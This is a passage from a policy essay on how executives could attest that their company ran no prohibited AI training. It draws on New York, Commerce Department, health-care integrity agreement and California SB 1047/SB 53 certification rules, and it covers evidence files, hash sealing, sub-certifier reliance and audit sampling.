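An inspector can check whether an interview took place by asking the supposed interviewee, without having to prove what the signer believed. Suppose a chief executive claims to have arranged 30 private interviews but invented ten of them. An inspector who speaks to five of the 30 named people, chosen at random, has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one who was never interviewed.

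The file also protects honest signers. If a prohibited run comes to light two years later, a tribunal will have to decide what it was reasonable for the signer to believe when they signed. By then nobody will remember exactly what the ledger looked like or how convincing an explanation sounded.

### What belongs in the file

| Item | What the company keeps | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The exact question, the date and the original reply, including refusals | Written denials from the two guilty unit heads |
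| Records reviewed | A copy of each record as the signer read it | The ledger, with the run listed as hardware testing |
| Warning signs | What looked odd, who investigated, and why the signer accepted the explanation | An engineer's report on the supposed test |
| Statements by sub-certifiers | Every draft, with the author of and reason for each change | A unit head's deleted words, "apart from the long test" |
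| Dissent | Each objection in its author's own words | The technical co-signer's doubts about the test |

The company has to save copies of records because live databases change. If a unit relabelled the hardware test after the attestation, an inspector who looked at the current ledger might blame the signer for missing something that was not there when they signed.

Drafts can reveal more than the finished statement. A lawyer might delete "apart from the long test" because it seemed vague, and the chief executive would then receive an unqualified statement from someone who had tried to mention a problem. Most edits are innocent, so the file should record the reason for each one.

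### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's financial regulator already requires a file of this kind. Since 2018, banks, insurers and other companies it licenses have had to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. On the original 2017 form, the signer stated that the company's cybersecurity programme complied "to the best of" their knowledge.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) replaced that form. A company must now certify by 15 April, with no knowledge qualifier, that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year. The certificate must rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance. "Determine" implies that the evidence exists before anyone signs, and "demonstrate" implies that an outsider could follow it.

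A company that cannot certify compliance must file a written acknowledgment instead. The acknowledgment identifies every section of the rules that the company did not materially comply with, describes the failures, and either gives a timetable for fixing them or confirms that the company has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer sign whichever form the company files. *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2023) quotes the department as wanting both signatures because the heads of the business and of its cybersecurity programme are both actively involved in compliance.

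The company must keep the supporting records for five years and produce them on request. Even if it certifies compliance, its records must identify every area that needed material improvement, the repairs made so far and the plans for the rest. When the New York State Department of Financial Services sets a penalty, it considers the company's good faith and whether a violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate, so good records could reduce the penalty.

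The new certificate is looser in one respect. As the law firm BakerHostetler points out in *Are You Ready for It?*, companies now need to certify only "material" compliance, which the regulation does not define. An AI agreement should avoid this word, because an executive might call the hidden run immaterial on the grounds that it used only 4 per cent of the company's computing.

The department penalised false certificates before the amendment. In a 2021 consent order, the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million for violations that included falsely certifying compliance for 2019. Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million in 2022 over failings in its cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering controls, and the department found that the company should not have certified compliance with either set of rules.

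The knowledge qualifier on the old form did not prevent these findings, but both companies settled, so no court tested the point. In both cases the company paid the penalty, and the false certificate was only one of several violations, so it is unclear how much the signature added to it.

### How the Commerce Department revised its certificate

The U.S. Department of Commerce investigates whether foreign companies sell goods in America at unfairly low prices or benefit from subsidies. It relies heavily on data from the companies and governments involved, and someone must certify each submission. In the old one-sentence certificate, reprinted in a supplemental rule in the Federal Register (2011), the signer stated that they had read the attached submission and that it was complete and accurate "to the best of my knowledge".

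This certificate had no date and did not identify the submission or the case. According to the interim rule that replaced it, the Federal Register's *Certification of Factual Information to Import Administration* (2011), one commenter had seen officials sign "blank checks" for several future submissions that they might never read.

Signers must now name the submission and the case, date their signature, and state that they prepared the submission or supervised its preparation. They acknowledge that the department may check the information and that American law punishes people who knowingly and wilfully make false statements to the government. They also acknowledge that the department may keep a submission, even if the company withdraws it from the case, to test the certificate.

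The chief executive would sign the same words every quarter, so an AI attestation could easily fail to show what the signature covers. It should therefore identify the quarter, the facilities and the evidence file behind it. The verifier should also keep any attestation that a company withdraws or replaces.

The revision did much less to show what signers had done before signing. The final rule in the Federal Register (2013) requires them to keep only the signed original of the certificate, for five years, which is also the time limit for prosecuting a false statement. The signature must be handwritten, because an official could claim that somebody else had attached a scanned one. The Department of Commerce explains in its FAQ, *Department's Regulation on Certification* (2026), that it may need the original if it refers a case to its inspector general or to prosecutors.

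The department kept the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" and refused to add a duty of reasonable inquiry. It argued in the Federal Register that the phrase already "necessarily incorporates some review or inquiry". But nobody has to record that review, so it would be hard to show that a signer had skipped it. One commenter complained that the interim rule deterred only intentional misrepresentation and so gave lawyers an incentive to be negligent.

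American customs rules require more. Traders who want lower duties under the agreement with South Korea sign a certificate, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, in which they take responsibility for proving their statements and agree to keep the necessary documents. Under a similar rule on FindLaw, anyone who certifies the origin of certain American exports must keep all supporting records for at least five years. Another rule, eCFR's *Maintenance of records*, lets importers base a claim on their own knowledge but still requires them to keep the documents that show the goods qualify.

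It is much easier to prove where a shipment came from than to prove that no prohibited training run took place. An AI agreement should therefore require signers to prove that they carried out the inquiry, but not to prove the outcome.

Some commenters wanted the Commerce certificate to list everyone who had contributed significantly to a submission. The department refused, partly because signers could then blame the others on the list. An AI agreement could record those names in an evidence file, and the chief executive would still be the one who answers for the attestation.

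Foreign company employees sign the same form as Americans, including the warning about criminal law, and may sign in their own language. Some commenters argued that the warning and the duty to keep the original for five years violated foreign governments' sovereign immunity, which generally protects states and their officials from other countries' courts. The department temporarily let foreign governments use the old form, then gave them a version without the warning. It kept the record-keeping duty and said that the change did not affect any penalties or immunities that might apply.

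The compromise suggests that rival states may be more willing to accept a duty to keep records than a threat of prosecution. The department also has a remedy that doesn't require prosecution. If a company's false certificate makes its data impossible to verify, the department may base its decision on assumptions unfavourable to the company. Similarly, if a company cannot produce the evidence file, a verifier could presume that the signer made no inquiry.

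### Sealing the file

A company that holds the only copy of its evidence file could rewrite it after an inspector starts asking questions. To make such changes detectable without revealing the contents at signing, the company can apply a public formula to the file and give the verifier the result, called a cryptographic hash. With the widely used SHA-256 formula, the hash is 64 characters long, however large the file is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. If inspectors later ask for the file, they can apply the same formula and compare the results.

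To prepare two different files with the same hash, a dishonest company would have to try about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, versions. Even if its 10,000 chips could test a version with every operation, this would take about 11 trillion quarters. But researchers have found weaknesses in some older hash formulas, so the verifier should be able to require a new one.

Very short documents need an extra step. If a unit head's entire answer is "no", the verifier could hash both "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it.

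The company can also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets inspectors check one document without seeing the rest. It hashes every document separately, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. With 1,024 documents, this takes ten rounds, so to reveal one interview note, the company hands over the note, its random number and ten other hashes. From these, inspectors can calculate the final hash and confirm that the note was in the file.

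A hash taken at signing cannot reveal earlier changes. If a manager rewrote a unit head's answer the week before, the hash would cover only the rewritten version. The company should therefore send the verifier a hash of new material every week.

Sealing also does not prove that a file is true or complete. An invented interview note has just as valid a hash as a real one, and the company could leave out an embarrassing warning. An index counting the documents of each type would expose some omissions, such as a missing reply from one of 60 unit heads. To find a warning that nobody filed, the verifier would need interviews, a whistleblower or outside records.

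A hash cannot restore a lost file either, so someone outside management, such as an independent director, should hold an encrypted copy. The copy would also help signers who have left the company. Commerce makes signers responsible for producing their original certificates, wherever these are stored. That is reasonable for a sheet of paper, but a former chief executive may need the file to defend themselves and cannot take it home, because it is full of trade secrets.

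Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping the file, but the company should keep it longer if an investigation is still open. Commerce rejected a similar proposal for long court cases, partly because the American government could collect the originals itself, which a foreign verifier might not be able to do.

### How a file can go wrong

Staff who expect inspectors to read the file will write for them. They might use a template to explain away every warning sign, an example of the cosmetic compliance that Krawiec criticises. Requiring original messages instead of summaries would make this harder, although staff can stage messages too. A company could also bury one serious doubt in thousands of pages, so the signer should list all the warning signs in one place.

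Other doubts may never reach the file. An engineer who thinks the hardware test looks odd may mention it only in conversation, for fear of getting a colleague into trouble. The chief executive may prefer this too, because a written warning could later help prove that the executive was aware that a breach was highly probable. Keeping the file would then encourage the ignorance it is supposed to prevent.

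One remedy is to ask every unit head what they could not explain that quarter. Suppose each of the 60 unit heads has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something odd, independently of the others. All 60 would have nothing to report in only about 5 per cent of quarters, and the chance of four such quarters in a row would be about one in 220,000. The true figures would vary between companies, but a long series of blank answers would suggest people were not reporting what they noticed. If a signer recorded a doubt and investigated it properly, a tribunal should also count that as evidence of diligence, even if the conclusion turned out to be wrong.

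Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, could keep much of the file from the verifier. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to what employees told a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, though not to the underlying facts. An AI developer could therefore have lawyers conduct all the interviews and then withhold the notes. Chinese lawyers have a duty of confidentiality, but Chinese law has traditionally had no close equivalent to the American privilege, so American and Chinese companies might disclose very different amounts.

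Even the single page that Commerce requires raised concerns about privilege. The department first told companies to keep the originals, then allowed their lawyers to store them as long as the signer could produce them on request. An AI agreement could let lawyers conduct interviews, provided their notes go into the file. Advice about whether to sign could remain confidential.

The file would also be valuable to a thief, because it would identify the company's largest jobs, its security weaknesses and the employees who had raised concerns. The company should store it offline and leave out code that the signer did not need to read. Inspectors could read individual documents on the company's premises. The director's encrypted copy gives thieves a second target, but without it the company could destroy the only copy of the evidence.

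### A draft clause on evidence

The following wording is new:

The company must keep an evidence file containing (a) every question asked in the inquiry and every original reply; (b) a copy of each record as the signer read it; (c) every warning sign, how it was investigated, and why the signer accepted any explanation; (d) every draft of each sub-certifier's statement, showing who made each change and why; and (e) every objection, unedited. Each week the company must send the verifier a cryptographic hash of new material. At signing it must send an index and a hash of the whole file, and the attestation must include that hash. The company must keep the file for five years or until any investigation ends, whichever is later. An independent director must hold an encrypted copy, which the signer may consult even after leaving the company. The company may withhold legal advice, but not the items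 listed above. If it cannot produce a file that matches the hash, a tribunal may presume that the signer made no inquiry, unless the signer shows that someone else lost or altered the file.

In the running example, the chief executive who never asked anyone would have almost nothing to seal. Inspectors who found the run a year later could prove from the index alone that the chief executive had not asked. If the two unit heads had deceived a diligent chief executive with forged test results, the file would contain the forgeries and the names of the people who supplied them. But a chief executive who had joined in the deception could have sealed the same forgeries, so a matching hash would not show whether the chief executive had been deceived.

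## Checking the people whose statements the signer relies on

Most of what the chief executive reads before signing comes from other people, especially the 60 unit heads who act as sub-certifiers. The chief executive can learn from their statements what is going on, but can also use them as an excuse for not knowing.

### How a chain of statements loses bad news

Suppose an engineer's work waits 35 hours while the supposed hardware test occupies every chip. The engineer tells a team leader that no test should take that long. The team leader writes, "To the best of my knowledge, my team broke no rules, but I can't account for the long test." The unit head deletes the second half because the test belonged to another unit. The unit head then signs a statement that the unit complied, to the best of the unit head's knowledge and relying on the team leaders. An assistant tells the chief executive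 that all 60 units have returned clean statements.

Nobody in this chain lied. Each qualifier limited a statement to what its signer knew, and the doubt disappeared because nobody was responsible for passing it on. The chief executive knows no more than before, but now has 60 signatures to point to. A chain of sub-certifications can therefore make a failure to find out look like evidence of care.

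Each extra layer of signatures makes the chief executive less likely to hear about a doubt, though it may look like extra caution. If each level passes on a doubt 70 per cent of the time, the doubt gets through three levels 34 per cent of the time (0.7³) and four levels 24 per cent of the time.

Many American companies built chains of written assurances from subordinates to support the certificates that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives to sign. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules call for these chains, as the securities lawyer Dave Lynn points out in *One More Anniversary* (2022). He explains that executives like them because a prosecutor must prove that an executive wilfully signed a certificate knowing the report was deficient, and this is harder if subordinates had said in writing that the report was fine.

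Lynn also warns that people may treat sub-certification as a formality, and that it can look like a way for executives to shift responsibility to their staff. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, similarly warns that although the law was meant to make the buck stop with the chief executive and chief financial officer, sub-certifications may mean that it stops elsewhere or that "no one knows where it stops". Both recommend sub-certifications as part of a disciplined process, but not as a substitute for the signer's own work.

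### Experiments on delegation and blame

Laboratory experiments suggest that delegation can change both how people behave and whom others blame. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A participant could therefore get a selfish result without choosing it. A chief executive has a similar opportunity when appointing unit heads, because he or she can favour those who never report problems.

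In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who is blamed for an unfair choice when it can be delegated. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone five, or unfairly, giving nine each to the first and second players and one each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, one of the two remaining players could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

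First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points. When they delegated the decision and the second player chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. First players also earned the most by delegating, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

The first players seem to have anticipated this. When nobody could punish them, 17 per cent delegated, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. These groups had only 35 and 36 first players. But in a ten-round version, delegation rose as players gained experience, from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second.

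In another version, the first player could choose a fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split. This is closer to a chief executive who would never order a breach but leaves the decision to people who might. First players who delegated and got an unfair result lost 1.53 points, which was not significantly different from 1.31.

The comparison with attestations is imperfect. The students delegated a decision, whereas a chief executive who relies on sub-certifiers delegates fact-finding. The stakes were also small, about $2.40 a point, and a tribunal would follow written rules. But its members may share the instinct to blame whoever was closest to the act, so the rule on reliance should repeat that the signer remains responsible.

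Good intentions at the top may not be enough either. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), principals set their agents targets with ethical limits, but the agents' choices still took money from third parties on average. The contract terms influenced what agents did even though nobody could enforce them, which is some reason to think the wording of a sub-certifier's statement matters.

### Integrity agreements in American health care

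The Office of Inspector General of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) deals with fraud against public health insurance programmes such as Medicare. When a company settles a fraud case, usually without admitting liability, the office may offer it a five-year corporate integrity agreement. As HHS-OIG explains in *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the company accepts new obligations and the office agrees not to seek the company's exclusion from those programmes.

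HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear, a health-care company, took effect on 10 April 2026. It requires the president and chief executive to certify compliance every year for the parts of the company they run, and lets the office add other certifiers. HHS-OIG's *Family Health Care Associates Corporate Integrity Agreement* starts with the managing member and the director of operations. Both agreements let the office require certification from less senior people who know more.

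The certificate in the Modern Nuclear agreement contains a knowledge qualifier and does not mention an inquiry, although under a separate provision certifiers are to draw on departmental data and conversations with staff. It is also in the present tense (the department "is in compliance"), so a unit head could truthfully sign the same words the day after a prohibited training run ended. The certificate in an AI agreement should cover the whole quarter.

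Exceptions are handled better, because certifiers write them below the certificate and anyone who still cannot sign must explain why in writing. The company includes the certifications in its annual report to HHS-OIG, so the regulator sees the certifications themselves, not just a manager's summary.

Separately, every board member must sign a resolution each year that the board "has made a reasonable inquiry" into the compliance programme and has concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the programme is effective. A board that cannot adopt the resolution must explain why in writing and describe what it is doing about the problem. The office can also ask for the information behind a resolution, which makes it risky to claim an inquiry that never happened.

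The agreement gives the board other sources of information. At least one board member must be independent, and the compliance officer, who may not work under the legal or finance department, can go directly to the board at any time. An outside expert reviews the compliance programme in the first and fourth years. Employees can report problems without going through a manager first. *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary on a similar agreement from March, concludes that a board can no longer rely on management's word alone.

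An independent reviewer also examines 50 randomly chosen financial arrangements between Modern Nuclear and those who send it business or receive business from it. If the company produces documents after the initial review, the reviewer must describe them in the report. The company cannot use attorney-client privilege to withhold information about the reviewer's work. The office may also make unannounced visits and interview willing employees without a company representative present.

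The sample tests the arrangements, not the managers' certificates. If the reviewer found an improper payment, someone would still have to check whether the manager responsible had certified that everything was in order. An AI agreement should make it routine to compare review findings with the certificates.

A false certificate can cost Modern Nuclear up to $50,000. It also counts as a material breach, for which HHS-OIG may exclude the company from public programmes for up to five years. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied. These penalties fall on the company, so a manager who signs carelessly risks little under the agreement itself.

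Individuals can still be penalized. The hospital operator Oglethorpe was already under a 2021 integrity agreement when it faced new fraud allegations. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the company and its top three executives accepted a ten-year exclusion starting in July 2026. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, describes the violations of the earlier agreement as alleged. The case shows that the office will use its strongest sanction, but also that five years of promised supervision did not prevent new allegations.

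These agreements are also rare. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review* counts 15 new ones in 2025, plus three organisations that refused to sign and went on a list for heightened scrutiny. The agreements apply to companies that the government already suspects, which may accept more intrusion than an AI developer with a clean record would.

### When the signer may rely on a statement

The health-care model needs four changes before it would suit an AI agreement.

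First, access to facts should determine who signs. A unit head may know less about a job than the engineer who schedules work on the chips or the administrator who stores the finished models. Volkswagen's false certifications that its diesel cars met American emissions limits, for example, depended on software that its engineers understood. The annex to the agreement should therefore list technical posts as well as management ones. Companies may resist, because the definition proposed earlier treats a company as knowing whatever its sub-certifiers know, and a longer list would increase what the company is held to know. The verifier should be able to add posts, as the health-care regulator can.

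Sub-certifiers should also state facts that someone else can check, as they do when answering the inquiry's fixed questions. FindLaw advises companies to tailor each statement to what the person knows and says that specific facts may be more useful than general conclusions. For example, a sub-certifier could list every job above 10²² FLOP, with its purpose and the name of someone outside the unit who used the results. An auditor could then call those people. Lynn notes that specific statements also protect an honest signer better, so both the signer and the verifier have reason to want them.

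The company should send each sub-certifier's exceptions, in the original words, to the verifier and the chief executive at the same time. The chief executive could add comments but not edit them. Direct delivery would prevent anyone from deleting an exception before the verifier sees it, whereas keeping the drafts in the evidence file would reveal a deletion only if an inspector later looked for it. However, some people may write less if a foreign inspector will read it. Others may protect themselves by listing every trivial irregularity, and three from each of 60 units would produce 180 a quarter. A standard form that asks for the size of the job involved would at least let the verifier read the exceptions about the largest jobs first.

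Under the fourth change, the chief executive could cite a sub-certifier's statement as a defence only if somebody outside the unit had tested it. A full audit of every statement would be expensive, so the test can have two levels. Staff would compare every statement with at least one record that its author does not control, such as the list of jobs the chips ran. They would then audit some statements fully by inspecting results, interviewing the people named and searching for unregistered models. The chief executive could rely on a statement that passed the first check unless a warning sign contradicted it.

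A refusal to sign would count as a warning. Lynn asks companies whether they have a plan for refusals, and under an AI agreement that plan should include telling the verifier. Otherwise a company could replace the person who refused with a colleague willing to sign, and the chief executive would again receive 60 clean statements.

### How many statements to audit

Suppose auditors choose n statements at random from a total of N, of which k are false. The chance that they pick at least one false statement is

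1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every statement picked is true. In the running example, N is 60 and k is 2, so with 30 audits the fraction is (30 × 29) ÷ (60 × 59), or about 25 per cent. The auditors therefore have about a 75 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two false statements.

Auditors may check a false statement without recognising that it is false, because the unit head may have forged the supporting evidence. The last two columns of the table assume that auditors recognise a false statement they check half the time.

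| Audits per quarter | Chance of picking a false statement | Chance of exposing one in a quarter | Chance over four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| 15 | 44% | 24% | 66% |
| 30 | 75% | 44% | 90% |
| 45 | 94% | 61% | 98% |
| 60 | 100% | 75% | Over 99% |

Thirty perfect audits would find as many problems as 60 that miss half. A company that can afford more auditing should therefore consider making each audit more thorough before adding more.

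The four-quarter figures assume that the breach continues and that the audit rounds are independent. A prohibited run that takes 35 hours may lead to false statements in only one quarter, which gives the auditors one 44 per cent chance of exposing it unless they go back to earlier quarters. The rounds may not be independent either, since a forgery that fools an auditor in March will probably fool another in June. If each of the two false statements has an even chance of fooling every auditor who checks it, 30 audits a quarter would expose the breach within a year about 72 per cent of the time, rather than 90 per cent.

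Auditors can improve the odds by using what they already know. Suppose they always audit the ten units that look riskiest, for example because they ran the largest jobs or gave evasive answers, and pick another 20 at random from the remaining 50. If either guilty unit is among the ten, they are certain to audit a false statement. If neither is, the chance is 64 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for 30 random audits. On average, the mixture is better than random audits alone as long as the auditors choose the ten units more accurately than chance.

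That advantage disappears if unit heads can predict the choice. If auditors selected all 30 units by published criteria, a guilty unit head who stayed outside the criteria would face no risk of being audited. If they instead used a rota that covered half the units each quarter, a unit that had just been audited would have three months to carry out a run that takes a day and a half. The random part of the sample guards against this, provided that every unit outside the high-risk group can be picked again the next quarter and that nobody knows the selection until all the statements are in.

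The verifier should choose which units to audit, because a chief executive who wanted to find nothing could steer the auditors towards harmless ones. The workload is manageable. If each audit takes two people a week, 15 people could complete 30 audits in the month after the quarter ends. The attestation deadline would have to allow for that month.

### A draft clause on reliance

The following wording is new:

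Everyone who holds a post listed in the annex is a sub-certifier, and the verifier may add posts. Sub-certifiers must list every computing job above 10²² FLOP run in their area during the quarter, with its purpose and who outside the unit used the results, and must describe anything they cannot explain. The company must send every statement, exception and refusal to the verifier, unedited, when the signer receives it. The signer may rely on a statement only if someone outside the unit has checked it against a record that the sub-certifier does not control, and no unresolved warning sign contradicts it. Once all the statements are in, the verifier selects at least half for full audit, some because of their risk and the rest at random. The audits must finish before the signer signs. The signer remains responsible for the attestation even when relying on other people's statements.

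In the running example, each guilty unit head could name the other as the person who used the results of the hardware test. This might pass the first check, because the ledger shows a long test. But a job that large would put both units in the high-risk group, and auditors would ask to see the results. If the unit heads produced two separate forgeries, each with an even chance of success, the audits would expose the run 75 per cent of the time. If they used the same forgery, the figure would be closer to 50 per cent, and a chief executive who had followed every step might still sign without knowing about the run.

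## Keeping honest people willing to sign

An attestation protects the verifier only if careful people are willing to sign it. A careful executive will read the penalties, think about what 60 unit heads might be hiding, and perhaps turn down the job. The job may then go to someone reckless who hardly notices the risk, or to someone with few assets and no career ahead who doesn't mind it. A clause strict enough to catch evasive signers could therefore leave a company with a worse signer.

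Suppose that 100 people could run an AI company, and that 80 of them would inquire properly. If a strict clause drives away half of the careful 80 and none of the careless 20, careless people rise from 20 per cent of the pool to 33 per cent (20 out of 60). The clause would have to make careless signers behave much better just to offset that increase.

New York's financial regulator and California's legislature both faced this objection and responded by withdrawing a threat of prosecution. They also made less noticed concessions that matter more for an AI agreement.

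### New York's certificate on money laundering

In February 2015, Benjamin Lawsky, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, proposed that senior executives personally attest to their institutions' compliance systems. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, recounts his reasons in a comment letter, *Proposed Addition of Part 504 to Title 3 NYCRR* (2016). He blamed failures to catch money laundering partly on inexperience and partly on "willful blindness", as when managers set a filter so high that it missed suspicious transactions.

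The resulting proposal, Part 504, came out in December 2015 and covered banks, check cashers and money transmitters. The governor described its certificate as "modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley", according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2016). Every year the chief compliance officer would certify that he or she had reviewed the monitoring systems, or had someone else review them, and that the systems met all of the rule's 20-plus requirements.

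The proposed form contained a knowledge qualifier, under which signers vouched for its accuracy "to the best of their knowledge". But under a separate clause, an officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could face criminal penalties. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr, pointed out that the two provisions conflicted, because an officer could sign in good faith, be mistaken and still have broken the rule.

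The Association of Corporate Counsel, writing on behalf of its members and 74 compliance officers and general counsel, objected that the rule came close to strict liability (liability without fault) and required "omniscience" about everyone involved. A compliance officer might face prosecution because a supplier's software had misclassified some transactions. Compliance officers also often lack the power to fix the problems they find, because other people control the budget. The association predicted that conscientious people would avoid companies whose controls were not already impeccable, making it hardest to hire a good compliance officer at the companies that most needed one.

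The Electronic Transactions Association, a payments industry group, made a similar prediction in its *Letter to New York Department of Financial Services re Proposed Rules* (2016). It also complained that officers would have to certify compliance with vague requirements, such as that documentation be "easily understandable", with no indication of who had to understand it. The group wanted officers to certify only that the systems were "reasonably designed" to comply.

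The New York Department of Financial Services published the final version of its rule, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, in June 2016. The table compares the rule's two versions.

| Subject | December 2015 proposal | June 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Chief compliance officer or equivalent | Every board member, or one or more senior officers |
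| Inquiry | Reviewed the systems, or had someone review them | Reviewed the necessary documents and took "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance |
| Knowledge qualifier | Covers the whole certificate | Covers only the statement that the systems comply |
| Criminal penalties | Possible for an "incorrect or false" certificate | Not mentioned |
| Supporting records | No specific duty to keep them | Kept for five years |
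| Weakening the systems to avoid reports | Banned | No specific ban, but the company must document known weaknesses |

New York's final rule on anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring kept the proposal's "to the best of" the signer's knowledge qualifier but narrowed it. The proposal applied the qualifier even to the signer's statement about their own review. The final rule removed it from that statement, so an officer who certifies without reviewing anything has certified something plainly false. *New York Listens to ABA in Finalizing AML Monitoring Requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2016), from the American Bankers Association, nonetheless presented the outcome as a victory in which a certificate to the best of the signers' beliefs had replaced one with personal liability.

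The regulator probably lost little by dropping the criminal clause. The clause did not identify the crime, and the Association of Corporate Counsel found only one criminal provision among the laws that the regulator cited as authority. That provision, Section 672 of the state's banking law, covers false entries made with intent to deceive. It still applies, as Comizio, Kaplan and Kowalski (2016) told their clients in *NYDFS Issues New AML/Sanctions Program Requirements*. The regulator therefore gave up a threat to punish honest mistakes, which it might never have been able to carry out. It may also have lost some deterrence, because even a vague threat can frighten people into checking.

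The deleted ban was a bigger loss. The proposal would have barred banks from altering their monitoring to avoid filing reports of suspicious activity, or because they lacked the staff to review all the alerts. An AI developer whose staff could not keep up with the warning signs in the compute ledger might likewise raise the threshold for what counts as one. The chief executive could then complete every step of the inquiry while asking fewer awkward questions.

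Two other changes would be risky for an agreement to copy. Letting a company choose which senior officer signs answers the complaint about authority, but the company may choose whoever is least likely to object. Requiring "all steps necessary" may be harsher than it looks, because if a system turns out not to comply, a regulator could argue that the signer cannot have taken all the steps necessary to confirm compliance. A closed list of steps, plus a duty to follow up warning signs, is fairer to the signer.

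The regulator also softened the requirements themselves. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the final rule requires only that the systems be "reasonably designed" for their purpose. That made the certificate easier to sign without changing its form. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can't be softened with a reasonableness standard, so in an AI agreement any relief for honest signers has to come from the rules on liability.

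### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California came closer to requiring signatures from AI executives. The Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some large modifications of those models. The July 2024 version of the bill required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer complied with its safety duties. The certificate had no knowledge qualifier.

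The signed document also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and contact details for any outsiders the officer had relied on. This resembles the statement about inquiry proposed for an AI agreement, although the bill let the signer choose which steps to take.

Critics focused on the word "perjury". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to foresee every harmful use of their models and could go to prison for up to four years if they failed. It quoted the policy researcher Dean Ball, who suggested that if a hacker used a chatbot to write a convincing email to staff at a wastewater plant, the chatbot's developer might be investigated for perjury. The group expected such threats to drive developers out of California.

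Defenders of the bill replied that this misunderstood perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a conviction in California requires proof that someone wilfully declared information true while knowing it was false. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Prosecutors also rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove.

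The defenders had the better reading of the law. The critics were also attacking an earlier version of the bill, which required developers to certify that a model had no "hazardous capability". By July, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and it defined that assurance as less than full or practical certainty. But Brookings acknowledges the fear that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause, and the defenders' argument does not remove that fear. An innocent person can lose years and a job to an investigation, even if it never leads to a conviction.

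In August the California Legislature removed the perjury clause from SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certificate became a "statement of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. The version the legislature passed at the end of the month still required the signing officer to describe his or her own checks.

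This concession made almost no difference in the case of a chief executive who never asked, because that executive believes the statement and a perjury charge would have failed anyway. The clause would have been most useful against officers who lied about their checks. People know whether they read a report or met an engineer, so a false claim to have done so is seldom an honest mistake. An AI agreement could therefore keep criminal penalties for lying about the checks. These should worry careful signers much less than a criminal penalty for being wrong about the outcome.

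Another August amendment did more damage. Under the July text, a developer could have to pay a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the training cost for a first violation. For a model above the $100 million threshold, that maximum was at least $10 million. The final bill allowed the penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings calls this narrowing of enforcement the most significant amendment and attributes it to a request from the AI company Anthropic.

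In an agreement limiting training, penalizing signers only when a breach causes harm would nearly destroy their incentive to inquire, because a prohibited run may hurt nobody for years. In the earlier model, where the penalty applied only if there was a breach, a signer who saw a 5 per cent risk of one needed to face a penalty of 600 to have enough reason to inquire. If the breach also had to cause harm, and one in a hundred did, the penalty would have to be 60,000.

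Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no executive ever had to sign the certificate, and neither side's prediction about what executives would do was tested.

### Good faith in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

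The exemption requires that the signer sincerely believed the statement and that it was reasonable to make. A chief executive who never asked about training runs may sincerely believe that there were none, but would struggle to show that saying so was reasonable. The federal bill in the House of Representatives has the same two-part exemption. Both exemptions protect honest signers better than strict liability does, and they reward ignorance less than the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" does.

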